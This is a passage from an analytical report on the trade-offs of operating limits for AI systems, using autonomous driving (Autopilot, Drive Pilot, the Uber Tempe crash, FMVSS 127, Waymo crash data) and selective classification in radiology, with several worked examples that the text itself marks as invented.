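The invented figures from the start of the section allow a rough comparison between stopping and driving on. Suppose one in 1,000 stops in a motorway lane leads to a harmful collision, and the next exit is 2 km away. If the car causes harm once in 100,000 km outside its permitted conditions, driving to the exit carries a risk of one in 50,000, which is fifty times smaller than the risk of stopping. But that rate is an average over all conditions outside the permitted ones. If the rain is so heavy that the car would cause harm once in 1,000 km, driving to the exit carries a risk of one in 500. That is twice the risk of stopping, so the car should stop. The two risks are equal when the car would cause harm once in 2,000 km.

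Developers can make the choice less stark by testing the car in harsher conditions than they permit. If the campus shuttle may run in rain of up to 5 mm per hour but its developers have tested it at 10, rain of 8 mm per hour is outside its permitted conditions but within its tested ones, so it can drive on slowly to a safe place to stop. The permitted limit then works as an early warning, and exceeding it slightly does much less harm.

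### What field data would settle

Crash counts can't show how dangerous it is to use Autopilot outside its permitted conditions, because nobody has published how much driving takes place in those conditions. About a quarter of the 106 crashes in NHTSA's 2022 review mainly involved conditions that the manual warned about. If those conditions made up 5% of the distance driven on Autopilot, there were about six times as many crashes per mile in them as in other conditions. If they made up 25%, the crash rates were the same, and if they made up 40%, the rate was half as high in the conditions the manual warned about.

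The NTSB asked in 2017 for manufacturers to report the miles driven with automation switched on. In 2020 it added that Tesla's logs could show how often drivers left the operational design domain (ODD), but Tesla's lawyers replied that the company had no data analysis of drivers' habits. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, and for the intervals between an obstruction first coming into view, the system recognising it, the driver receiving an alert and the system disengaging. Those intervals would show whether warnings come early enough for drivers to act on them.

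To measure what share of the AI's driving falls outside its permitted conditions, analysts would have to split the mileage by road type and weather. They couldn't rely on the car's own classification, since a car that fails to detect fog will log the trip as clear. Independent reviewers could instead label a random sample of recordings. If the share were 0.5%, about 19,000 one-minute clips would be enough to estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points. The same labels would show both when the car missed a prohibited condition and when it reported one that wasn't there.

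Measuring the harm requires far more driving. If one harmful event occurs per 100,000 km driven outside the domain, analysts need 3 million km of such driving to expect 30 events. If only 0.5% of all distance driven is outside the domain, they need 600 million km in total, or less than 200 km from each of the 3.2 million vehicles in NHTSA's investigation. A manufacturer could also switch on a strict location limit in a random half of its cars and compare how far each half drives outside the domain. If warnings alone kept that distance nearly as low as the strict limit did, that would provide the evidence now missing for Tesla's reliance on the driver.

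## How much usefulness a restriction costs

A location limit strict enough to prevent the crashes in Williston and Delray Beach would also have taken Autopilot away from every attentive driver on similar roads. Engineers disagree about how much usefulness such limits sacrifice for a given reduction in risk. Supporters of tight limits expect most of the danger to lie in a small share of cases, so that handing those cases to people would make the AI much safer and leave it most of its work. Carmakers who prefer broad functions expect the limits to remove so much that few customers will pay for the rest. There is some support for the first view in German breast screening, while the experience of Drive Pilot, a motorway system from Mercedes-Benz, mostly supports the second.

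### Declining uncertain cases

The trade-off is easiest to calculate for a model that judges cases one at a time and may decline any of them. Machine-learning researchers call this selective classification. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) describes it as a pair of functions: a predictor that produces an answer, and a gate that releases the answer or withholds it. The gate usually compares a confidence score with a threshold. Two quantities describe the result:

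coverage = cases accepted / all cases

selective risk = errors among the accepted cases / cases accepted

Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans and gets 200 wrong, an error rate of 2%. It then declines the 2,000 scans it is least certain about, which include 150 of the errors. That leaves 50 errors in 8,000 scans, so coverage is 80% and selective risk is 0.625%. The error rate has fallen by more than two thirds, but people now have 2,000 scans to read.

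A stricter threshold lowers coverage further. Plotting selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. The first two rows below come from the example, and the last two continue it with invented figures:

| Scans declined | Coverage | Errors left | Selective risk | Extra scans for people, per error avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 | 2% | |
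| 2,000 | 80% | 50 | 0.625% | 13 |
| 4,000 | 60% | 20 | 0.33% | 67 |
| 6,000 | 40% | 8 | 0.2% | 167 |

Each step passes the same number of extra scans to people, but the last step avoids far fewer errors than the first. Supporters of restriction tend to be thinking of the first step, while critics tend to be thinking of the last.

Researchers often summarise the whole risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where smaller is better. However, a hospital runs its model at only one threshold, so it learns more from the risk at the coverage where it has enough staff to handle the cases the model declines. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), which tests models on scientific claims, reports both the area and the risk at 80% and 90% coverage.

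Selective risk leaves out the declined scans. The model got 150 of those 2,000 wrong, or 7.5%. If people also get 7.5% of them wrong, the hospital still makes 200 errors and has more work.

### Why the order matters

The reduction in risk depends on whether the model is least confident where it is most often wrong. Here is the same model with four different confidence scores, declining 2,000 scans each time:

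| Confidence score | Errors among the declined scans | Selective risk at 80% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks every error below every correct answer | 200 | 0% |
| Ranks most errors low, as in the example | 150 | 0.625% |
| Has no connection with errors | 40 | 2% |
| Is high for every error | 0 | 2.5% |

The model makes the same 200 errors in every row, so a hospital that compares products only by overall accuracy could easily buy the wrong one. A model whose confidence scores are always too high as probabilities can still decline the right scans if the scores put the scans in the right order, which is why *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats the ordering as central.

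Even with a fairly good score, declining more cases lowers the selective risk only if the newly declined cases have a higher error rate than the cases accepted so far. If the second batch of 2,000 scans had contained just ten errors, declining it would have raised the risk from 0.625% to 0.67%. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) distinguishes, for systems that rank options, the settings where declining more cases steadily improves results from those where it can do harm.

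*Knowing When to Quit* (2026) traces the theory of this trade-off to work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. In 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to deep neural networks, using the probability a network assigns to its top answer as the confidence score. Their method sets the confidence threshold so that the risk stays below a chosen level with high probability.

That guarantee holds only while new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020) recommended selective classification for cars despite the loss of coverage. But a detector tuned on dry roads might match the second row of the table in summer and the last row when it first snows.

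Limits on operating conditions involve the same trade-off, but they are based on factors such as the weather or the type of road instead of a confidence score. In the earlier example of a pedestrian detector, excluding only conditions that were both rainy and dark left 99% coverage and cut failures from 11.8 per million inputs to 1.8. That reduction is well worth the lost coverage. Excluding all rain and all darkness would cut failures only a little further, to 1 per million, and reduce coverage to 90%. Widening the exclusion would therefore give up nine times as much driving as the first exclusion did, for less than a tenth of the benefit, although a manufacturer whose target is 1 per million may have to do it.

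### Chest X-rays and mammograms

Radiology suits selective use because most screening images are normal and a person can read any image the AI does not report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article from 2026, proposes letting an AI report the X-rays it classifies as normal without a radiologist. Radiologists would read the others, and a doctor could still ask for a radiologist's opinion on any X-ray the AI had reported.

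The article's main argument for automation is the shortage of radiologists. The UK has 30% fewer than it needs, and an estimated 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. Chest X-rays make up around 40% of diagnostic imaging, so automating half of them would take about a fifth of all examinations off radiologists' lists. It would save less than a fifth of their reading time, because a chest X-ray is quicker to read than most CT or MRI scans.

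The number of missed findings depends on the patients as well as on the software. According to *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a rapid review of the evidence, between 1% and 20% of chest X-rays show some pathology. Suppose a system correctly clears half of the normal X-rays and wrongly clears 1% of the abnormal ones. For 100,000 X-rays, the results at the two ends of that range would be:

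| | 1% show pathology | 20% show pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared by the AI | 49,510 | 40,200 |
| Abnormal X-rays among them | 10 | 200 |
| Selective risk | 0.02% | 0.5% |
| Left for radiologists | 50,490 | 59,800 |

With the same software and threshold, a hospital with sicker patients automates less and misses twenty times as much. A threshold that works for screening healthy people may therefore be unacceptable in an emergency department.

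Radiologists would also have missed some of those abnormal X-rays. The review suggests that reading long runs of normal images may make them more likely to overlook a finding. To measure how many of the AI's misses radiologists would have caught, researchers would have to give the cleared X-rays to radiologists who don't know the AI's result.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German study from 2025, measured reading times in routine care with an AI that tagged 56.7% of screening examinations as normal. Radiologists still read every examination, but they spent a mean of 39 seconds on those tagged normal and 67 seconds on the rest. Examinations that triggered the AI's "safety net" took longest, with a median of 99 seconds, compared with 16 for those tagged normal.

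The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal. The cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group (confidence interval 4.9% to 29.9%). The rate at which women were called back for further tests would have been 15% lower.

Based on the study's mean times, skipping those examinations would have saved about 43% of the remaining reading time, less than 56.7%, because the AI clears the quick ones. The share of cases covered will therefore usually overstate the share of work saved.

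These figures are encouraging, but they don't show that clearing the examinations has no drawbacks. The calculation compares the whole AI-supported programme with the control group, so extra cancers found with the AI's help on the other examinations could hide cancers missed among the cleared ones. The detection rate also excludes cancers that screening misses, which are found later, when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. The radiologists in the study read a normal mixture of examinations, and they might stay more alert or tire sooner if they read only the harder ones.

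### Mercedes Drive Pilot

A radiologist can read a scan that the AI leaves unread whenever there is time, but a driver has to take over within seconds when a car reaches a stretch of motorway where its automated system doesn't operate. The best-known commercial test of whether customers accept having to take over this quickly is Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that let the driver read or watch a film while the car drove itself.

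Mercedes-Benz (2021) announced on 9 December 2021 that Germany's motor transport authority had approved the system under UN Regulation 157, making it the first carmaker to meet those requirements. The approval covered speeds of up to 60 km/h, and Mercedes-Benz counted more than 13,100 km of suitable German motorway, according to DW. According to SlashGear's *We Tried Mercedes' Self-Driving Electric Car That You Can Buy Today*, the car also needed a vehicle ahead to follow, daylight, good weather, and a divided highway that the company had already mapped. Water sensors in the wheel arches checked how slippery the road was.

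Sales in Germany began in May 2022. Fortune (2024) reported a price of €5,000 to €7,000 for three years in Europe and $2,500 a year in the United States.

The American limits were similar. California DMV (2023) allowed the system on highways in five regions and on Interstate 15 towards Nevada, in daylight and at no more than 40 mph (64 km/h). The permit excluded city and county streets, construction zones, flooded roads, heavy rain, heavy fog and any other weather found to affect the system's performance. Owners had to watch a training video before Mercedes-Benz would activate the system.

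In December 2024 the German authority approved a faster version of Drive Pilot. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) gives its limit as 95 km/h, "under certain conditions", on the whole 13,191 km autobahn network. Existing owners received it free. The car still had to follow another vehicle, and its view of the road had to match the detailed map, according to T3. The 40 mph limit in many accounts of Drive Pilot is therefore the American one, and from early 2025 German customers could go about one and a half times as fast.

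A year later, Mercedes-Benz dropped the system from the new S-Class, its flagship car, as Dnistran reported in January 2026 in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. Company spokesman Tobias Mueller said Mercedes-Benz did not want to sell a system that "doesn't have much benefits" for customers, and that a more useful one would follow in two or three years. The company also told WardsAuto that certifying a Level 3 system state by state in the US remained complex.

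Other carmakers reached the same decision. BMW is dropping its own Level 3 system from the 7 Series this year, and Stellantis shelved its programme in 2025, according to S&P Global (2026). BMW's head of development said there was not enough demand to make Level 3 profitable. Stellantis cited high costs, the difficulty of validation and limited customer interest.

The company's plans are less clear. In an interview with Dickmann (2026) in June, Georges Massing of Mercedes-Benz said that customers had liked Drive Pilot but wanted it to do more. He promised that Level 3 would return and be usable more often, at up to 130 km/h and in more kinds of weather. By November, however, the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was saying that a company that enters the market too early may still have to work out what customers really want, according to Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від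 просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США*. Auto24, which relays an interview in the American magazine Road & Track, adds that Mercedes-Benz now plans to skip Level 3 and move to Level 4, no earlier than 2030.

Burzer's explanation fits what Mueller said in January, so the company has been consistent about why it withdrew the first version, though not about what will replace it. The case is an imperfect test of operating limits because Drive Pilot was also expensive to build and faced legal obstacles. A cheaper system with the same limits might have stayed on the market.

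### How much driving the limits exclude

The length of the permitted network is a poor guide to coverage. Drive Pilot had about 13,100 km of motorway at 60 km/h and 13,191 km at 95 km/h, yet drivers could use the faster version far more often. A better measure is the number of hours in which every condition holds at once:

usable hours = hours driven × share on permitted roads × share of that time at permitted speeds × share of that in daylight × share of that in suitable weather and outside roadworks

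Suppose a German customer drives 400 hours a year, 35% of them on motorways. Traffic moves at no more than 60 km/h, with a vehicle ahead to follow, for 15% of the motorway time. At 95 km/h the share rises to 45%, and for a version that reaches 130 km/h and needs no vehicle ahead it is 95%. Three quarters of the driving is in daylight, and weather and roadworks allow the function for 80% of the time. All these shares are invented. The price is €2,000 a year, the middle of the European range that Fortune reported:

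| Version | Usable hours per year | Share of all driving | Price per usable hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 60 km/h, daylight | 13 | 3% | €159 |
| Up to 95 km/h, daylight | 38 | 9% | €53 |
| Up to 130 km/h, daylight | 80 | 20% | €25 |
| Up to 130 km/h, day and night | 106 | 27% | €19 |

Only the limit on speed looks severe on its own, but together the limits leave the first version idle for 97% of the driving. Because the shares multiply, lifting one limit adds more hours when the others are looser. Allowing the system to run at night adds about four hours a year to the 60 km/h version and 27 to the 130 km/h version. A manufacturer should therefore usually start with the limit that excludes the most driving, even if another would be easier to remove.

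The shares are not really independent, but the formula assumes they are when an analyst takes each one from separate statistics. Rain slows traffic, so a ban on using the function in rain removes a larger share of the slow hours than of the year as a whole. A carmaker could avoid the guesswork by having its cars record, for each minute of driving, which limits would have kept the function off.

Total usable hours can overstate a system's usefulness, because those hours are split into separate periods. Someone can answer letters or watch an episode of something in forty continuous minutes, but ten periods of four minutes are much less useful because of the constant interruptions. S&P Global mentions regular deactivation as one reason an early Level 3 system disappointed its customers.

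### Costs that engineering can recover

Some of these losses reflect the state of the evidence or the law when the product was launched. Raising the system's top speed from 60 to 95 km/h required only new software and a new approval. According to SlashGear, German rules at the time of the launch also limited Level 3 systems to 60 km/h if they could not change lanes and pull over by themselves. Mercedes-Benz aimed to reach 130 km/h by the end of the decade, and its engineers wanted the system to work at that speed at all times of day and without a vehicle ahead, according to Carsales.

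A model that declines cases can recover coverage in a similar way, either by making fewer errors or by ranking them better. If the scan-reading model had the perfect score in the earlier table, it could decline 200 scans instead of 2,000 and make no errors on the rest. El-Yaniv and Wiener showed that, in a setting without noise, a model can avoid errors while its coverage approaches 100% as the number of training examples grows. Real images contain noise, so two X-rays can look the same when only one of the patients has a tumour. No confidence score can separate them, and the hospital has to send both to a radiologist or accept the error.

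Hardware costs are harder to reduce. Mercedes-Benz duplicated the important functions of the steering, brakes and electrical systems in Drive Pilot cars because the driver might not be watching the road when something failed. The car needs these duplicates whether it drives itself for 13 hours a year or 106, so a tight limit reduces the benefit but not the hardware cost. The supervised system that replaced Drive Pilot does without full redundancy and works on many more roads, but the driver loses the free time that was the reason for buying Drive Pilot.

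Other losses of usefulness last as long as the limit does. At 95 km/h a car takes about 17 minutes longer to cover 100 km than at 130 km/h, however good its network becomes, just as the force-limited robot arm works more slowly however well its controller plans. If a manufacturer chose 95 km/h because it had not yet tested the system at higher speeds, more testing can allow it to raise the limit and remove the delay. If it chose 95 km/h so that people could survive the network's worst mistake, a better record is evidence that the mistake has become rarer but not that it has become less severe. The manufacturer then has to decide whether that rarity justifies giving up the protection.

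## Whether a restriction lowers total harm or moves it

A limit that only slows a car down leaves the AI driving, but if a limit switches the AI off, someone or something else takes over or the task goes undone. Where people will make the journey anyway, the AI should be compared with the driver who would replace it, which requires harm rates for both. Opponents of tight limits make this comparison, noting that the replacement may be tired, drunk or distracted, while supporters tend to compare the AI with a parked car, which harms nobody.

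### What takes the AI's place

Suppose a limit bars the AI from some condition, such as darkness, in which people want to travel D kilometres. If h(AI) is the harm per kilometre from the AI in that condition, and h(R) the harm per kilometre from its replacement, the limit changes total harm by:

change in harm = D × (h(R) − h(AI))

Excluding the condition therefore raises total harm whenever h(R) is greater than h(AI). The AI's performance in other conditions makes no difference. Here are some invented figures for 100 million km of travel:

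| Condition | Distance | Harmful crashes per 10 million km, AI | Same, human drivers | Total if the AI drives | Total if people drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 80 million km | 2 | 5 | 16 | 40 |
| Darkness | 16 million km | 5 | 15 | 8 | 24 |
| Roadworks | 4 million km | 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 |

If the AI drives everywhere, there are 44 harmful crashes. Excluding roadworks from the AI's driving cuts the total to 28, because people drive through them more safely than the AI does. A developer who looks only at the AI's own record will notice that it is two and a half times as dangerous in darkness as in daylight, and may exclude darkness too. That returns the total to 44, because people are even more dangerous than the AI in the dark.

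Sometimes nobody does the task. If s is the share that still gets done, and h(N) is the harm from leaving the rest undone, then:

change in harm = D × (s × h(R) + (1 − s) × h(N) − h(AI))

For an evening out, h(N) is close to zero, so barring the system from driving in the dark would lower total harm if fewer than a third of the trips still took place by car. In medicine, h(N) can be the largest term, because a tumour may grow if nobody reads the scan. If a hospital short of radiologists bars an AI from reporting X-rays, some patients may wait longer for their results.

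The same reasoning applies to a new service that attracts extra trips. If a robotaxi crashes a fifth as often as the driver it replaces, each replaced kilometre prevents four times as much harm as an extra kilometre adds. Crashes then increase only if the service adds more than four kilometres for each one it replaces. If nearly all its passengers would otherwise have taken the train, this could happen even with a tiny rise in total driving. Waymo's threshold therefore looks wrong. It argues that its robotaxis, which have over 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net rise in crashes.

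### Emergency braking

A limit on automatic emergency braking can protect one person and endanger another. Suppose a car at 60 km/h starts to brake 24 metres before a pedestrian. At 6 m/s², it stops just in time. If its maker has capped the braking at 3 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at about 42 km/h. The risk of death at that speed is roughly 15%, based on pooled crash estimates by Hussain and colleagues.

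Now suppose the road ahead is empty and the car brakes for one second by mistake. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car in front brakes at 6 m/s², the gap shrinks by nine metres before the two speeds match, compared with less than four metres under the cap. The cap could therefore protect a driver who follows too closely while putting a pedestrian at greater risk.

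Manufacturers can also limit the cases in which the system brakes, by making it wait for stronger evidence of a collision. In this invented example, the fleet would have 100 collisions without the system, each collision injures one person, and one false braking in 100 injures someone:

| Setting | Collisions prevented | False brakings | Injuries from remaining collisions | Injuries from false braking | Total |
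|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Cautious | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 50.5 |
| Medium | 80 | 500 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Sensitive | 90 | 3,000 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

The sensitive setting prevents ten more collisions than the medium one but adds 2,500 false brakings, so it is worth choosing only if fewer than one false braking in 250 injures someone. A manufacturer that doesn't know how often false braking injures people can't tell which setting is safer, and it will probably hear more complaints about false braking than about collisions the system might have prevented.

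### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's engineers chose a very strict limit on braking for their self-driving test cars. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's official investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reports that the car, a modified Volvo, had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and approached at 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting.

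The car's sensors detected Herzberg about six seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying her. Each time, it treated her as a new object and lost track of her earlier movement, as IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* explains. The designers had not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, the system identified a bicycle moving into the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop.

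Braking could still have made the collision less severe. But Uber had added a feature called action suppression, which delayed the response by one second to avoid unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. A car at 72 km/h that is 1.2 seconds from a pedestrian is about 24 metres away. If it braked immediately, with the half-second brake delay and the deceleration of 6 m/s² assumed earlier, it would hit the pedestrian at about 55 km/h, and the risk of death would fall from about 80% to 40%. If it waited a second first, it would reach the pedestrian before the brakes acted.

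The Volvo's factory emergency braking could have acted during that second, but Uber had disabled it because the Volvo's radar could interfere with Uber's own sensors, which left the operator to brake. *NTSB Sheds New Light on Self-Driving Uber’s Fatal Pedestrian Collision* quotes the safety board's preliminary findings, which describe a design that relied on the operator to intervene but did not alert them. Police concluded that the operator had been watching a television programme. Insurance Journal's *Uber Disabled Brake of Self-Driving Car in Arizona Fatal Crash* (2018) reports that the operator took hold of the steering wheel less than a second before impact and did not brake until after it.

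Uber had a sound reason to suppress false braking, since a test car that often brakes hard for no reason endangers the traffic behind it. But the one-second pause made sense only if something else could brake during that second. With the factory system off, only a person could, and that person had little reason to expect an emergency and got no useful warning of one.

### A minimum level of authority

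The US emergency braking rule takes the opposite approach and requires a minimum amount of braking authority. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, summarise its main requirements for new cars and light trucks:

- The car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 mph (100 km/h).
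- It must brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph (145 km/h), and with a pedestrian at up to 45 mph (72 km/h).
- It must detect pedestrians in darkness as well as in daylight.

NHTSA expected the standard to prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, replied that it would frustrate drivers and make cars more expensive without really improving safety.

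NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* also includes tests for false activation. In one, the car drives over a steel plate in the road, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system may not add braking of 0.25 g or more in either test. These tests catch a system that reacts to any metal object nearby, but the choice of setting depends on how often a car brakes for shadows, bridges or bends in 100 million km of ordinary traffic, which the tests can't show.

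The carmakers' association challenged the automatic emergency braking rule in court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031, but the 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts the change. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and its dangers.

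Nearly all new light vehicles in the United States already have some form of emergency braking, because 20 manufacturers have met a voluntary commitment to fit it, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The delay therefore affects how well the systems must work, not whether cars have them. By NHTSA's estimate, about 720 more people would die over two years without the standard if no manufacturer met it early. An early deadline might also lead manufacturers to sell systems that brake too readily, and any deaths these caused would have to be subtracted from the 720. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that the safety group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the delay unnecessary. The group finds it especially puzzling because the government is speeding up the deployment of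 automated cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

### Deploy early or wait

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research institute RAND compared a policy that allows automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. They modeled American road deaths under 500 scenarios, varying how quickly people adopt the cars and how quickly the cars improve.

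The policy of introducing autonomous vehicles sooner saved more lives in nearly all scenarios after 15 years and in every scenario after 30. The difference was thousands of lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

An important assumption in the model is that automated cars improve faster once they are on the road, but the finding that early use saves lives hardly depends on it. If automated cars are safer than the drivers they replace, and early use doesn't slow later adoption, then every year of use saves lives, and the model's main contribution is to estimate how many.

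The early policy could still save fewer lives overall if a serious crash turned the public against the technology. RAND quotes a figure of 35,200 deaths a year on American roads. At that rate, cars that are 10% safer and do a fifth of the driving would prevent about 700 deaths a year, while cars that are 90% safer and do half the driving would prevent nearly 16,000. Delaying that later stage by one year would cancel out more than 20 years of lives saved at the early stage. Nobody knows how likely such a delay is, but a rushed launch probably makes it more likely.

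Critics have also doubted that automated cars would become so much safer. The IIHS's *Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (2020) analysed 5,000 American crashes and estimated that better perception and freedom from incapacitation would prevent only about a third. To prevent the rest, developers would have to program the cars to put safety first. An industry group replied that developers already did this and that automated cars could avoid about 72% of crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Autonomous Vehicle Firms Dispute Insurance Study’s Low Estimate of Crash Prevention* (2020). Waymo's record now supports the higher figure, at least on the roads where its cars have driven.

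### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's own researchers published the most recent peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles (91 million km) without a human driver, through January 2025. The human crash rates come from police reports and state mileage data, matched to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo operated. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes with a reported injury, with an airbag deployment and with a suspected serious injury or death.

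The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. Those with a reported injury were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%), and those with an airbag deployment were 91% less frequent (76% to 98%). Kusano and colleagues did not find Waymo significantly worse than human drivers in any of the eleven crash types they compared.

Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. The ranges below are 95% intervals calculated from the number of Waymo crashes alone, so they treat the human benchmark as exact:

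| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The benchmark is less certain than these ranges suggest. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are never reported to police and raises the human rate to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be large, at about 74%, so whether Waymo's cars are safer on these streets doesn't depend on it.

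Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers outside the company, reached a similar result in *Rise of the machines*, a study for the IIHS. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The lower rate of being hit from behind suggests that Waymo's caution has not, on balance, moved harm to the traffic behind.

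In San Francisco, Waymo's figures show a 90% reduction in injury crashes, its largest in any city, while IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes. Minor collisions might explain part of the gap, as might Waymo's benchmark, which gives more weight to the busy areas where its cars drive most. Streetsblog NYC's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may also contribute.

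All these results hold only for the roads, speeds and weather in which the cars drove. Waymo's benchmarks exclude freeways, and its cities have little snow. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust them for the time of day. Its cars have also driven too few miles to test fatal crashes separately. A company can't use an 82% reduction on city streets to justify driving at 110 km/h, where there is less time to react to an error and a crash does more damage.

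The human benchmark may also differ from how people would travel without robotaxis. Some passengers would have driven home drunk, while others would have called a professional driver. Waymo knows of no public data good enough to compare its cars with taxis or ride-hailing. It cites a study that the insurer Swiss Re carried out with it, covering 25 million miles. Bodily injury claims for Waymo's cars were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for those from model years 2018 to 2021. The benefit is therefore similar whether robotaxis replace newer cars or average ones.

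### Who bears the risk

People can still object to an AI that greatly reduces total harm, because the people it injures may not be the people it saves. On this view, a company that puts a new danger on the road has a duty to bystanders that it cannot meet by preventing other people's crashes. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test. William Wallace of Consumers Union said after the crash that the car was far too dangerous to test anywhere but on a closed track, Insurance Journal reports.

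One way to express this is to give harm from the AI a weight w, greater than 1. Using the AI is then acceptable only if:

w × h(AI) < h(R)

For a car that is 10% safer than a human driver, the inequality fails when w exceeds 1.11, so anyone who gives imposed harm even slightly more weight would reject RAND's early policy. With 82% fewer injury crashes, w can be as high as 5.6. The moral disagreement therefore matters much less for Waymo's present service than for cars that are barely safer than human drivers. Teoh and colleagues also found that driverless cars were seldom the main contributor to their crashes, so applying w to every crash probably overstates the harm they impose.

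Pedestrians, who never chose the technology, also seem to be safer around Waymo's cars than around human drivers. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians in the cities where it operates. That weakens the objection on ordinary streets, but road workers could still face a higher risk if the cars handle roadworks badly, and an average over all pedestrians wouldn't show it.

A good average can hide such a condition. Suppose an AI has 82% fewer crashes than people overall, but crashes five times as often as they do in 2% of the distance. That 2% then accounts for more than half of its crashes. If people drove that distance instead, total crashes would fall by a further 44%. California imposed a similar limit in November 2026, when it barred Waymo from freeways after its cars had entered construction closures (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).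 Supporters of wide deployment have no reason to oppose such a limit if people do drive more safely there, because by the replacement inequality, it then lowers total harm.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, raises a different problem with averages. He tells Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the current version may differ from the one that drove most of the recorded miles. An update can also put the same flaw into every car at once, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. Reimer accepts human drivers as an initial benchmark but thinks robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" as they expand.

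### The data that are missing

Regulators could quickly fill one gap in the data by requiring American companies to report how far their automated vehicles drive. The companies must already report crashes, and Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily. Without mileage from the others, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) could compare only the mix of crash types between driverless and human-driven cars, not how often they crash. In a letter to NHTSA, IIHS (2026) asked for monthly mileage by location, standard codes for crash types, and the injury scale that police use.

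To apply the inequality to a particular limit, analysts also need the harm rates of both the AI and human drivers in the condition that the limit excludes. For a condition that makes up 1% of driving and is as dangerous for human drivers as the average city street, Waymo's benchmark implies that they have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. If the AI drove about 0.8 million miles in that condition without an injury crash, that would show with 95% confidence that it does better. Because the condition makes up 1% of driving, this takes 80 million miles in total, which Waymo passed long ago. The same test for serious injuries would take about 1.4 billion miles in total, five times what Waymo has driven so far. Injury data may therefore be enough to identify many dangerous conditions, if companies sort their mileage by weather, light and roadworks and someone collects the same figures for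 human drivers.

The share of trips that would still take place is harder to observe. Operators could ask a random sample of passengers how they would have travelled without the service, but people may not admit that they would have driven drunk. Analysts could get better evidence from a suspension by comparing car trips, public transport use and injuries in the affected area before and after it, using similar areas where the service continued as a control.

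A manufacturer could run the experiment for emergency braking by randomly giving half of its cars the medium setting and the other half the sensitive one, then counting every collision, including those in which another vehicle hits the car from behind. Counting only the frontal collisions that the system prevents would make the sensitive setting look safer than it is.

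## What evidence justifies widening a limit, and when to restore it

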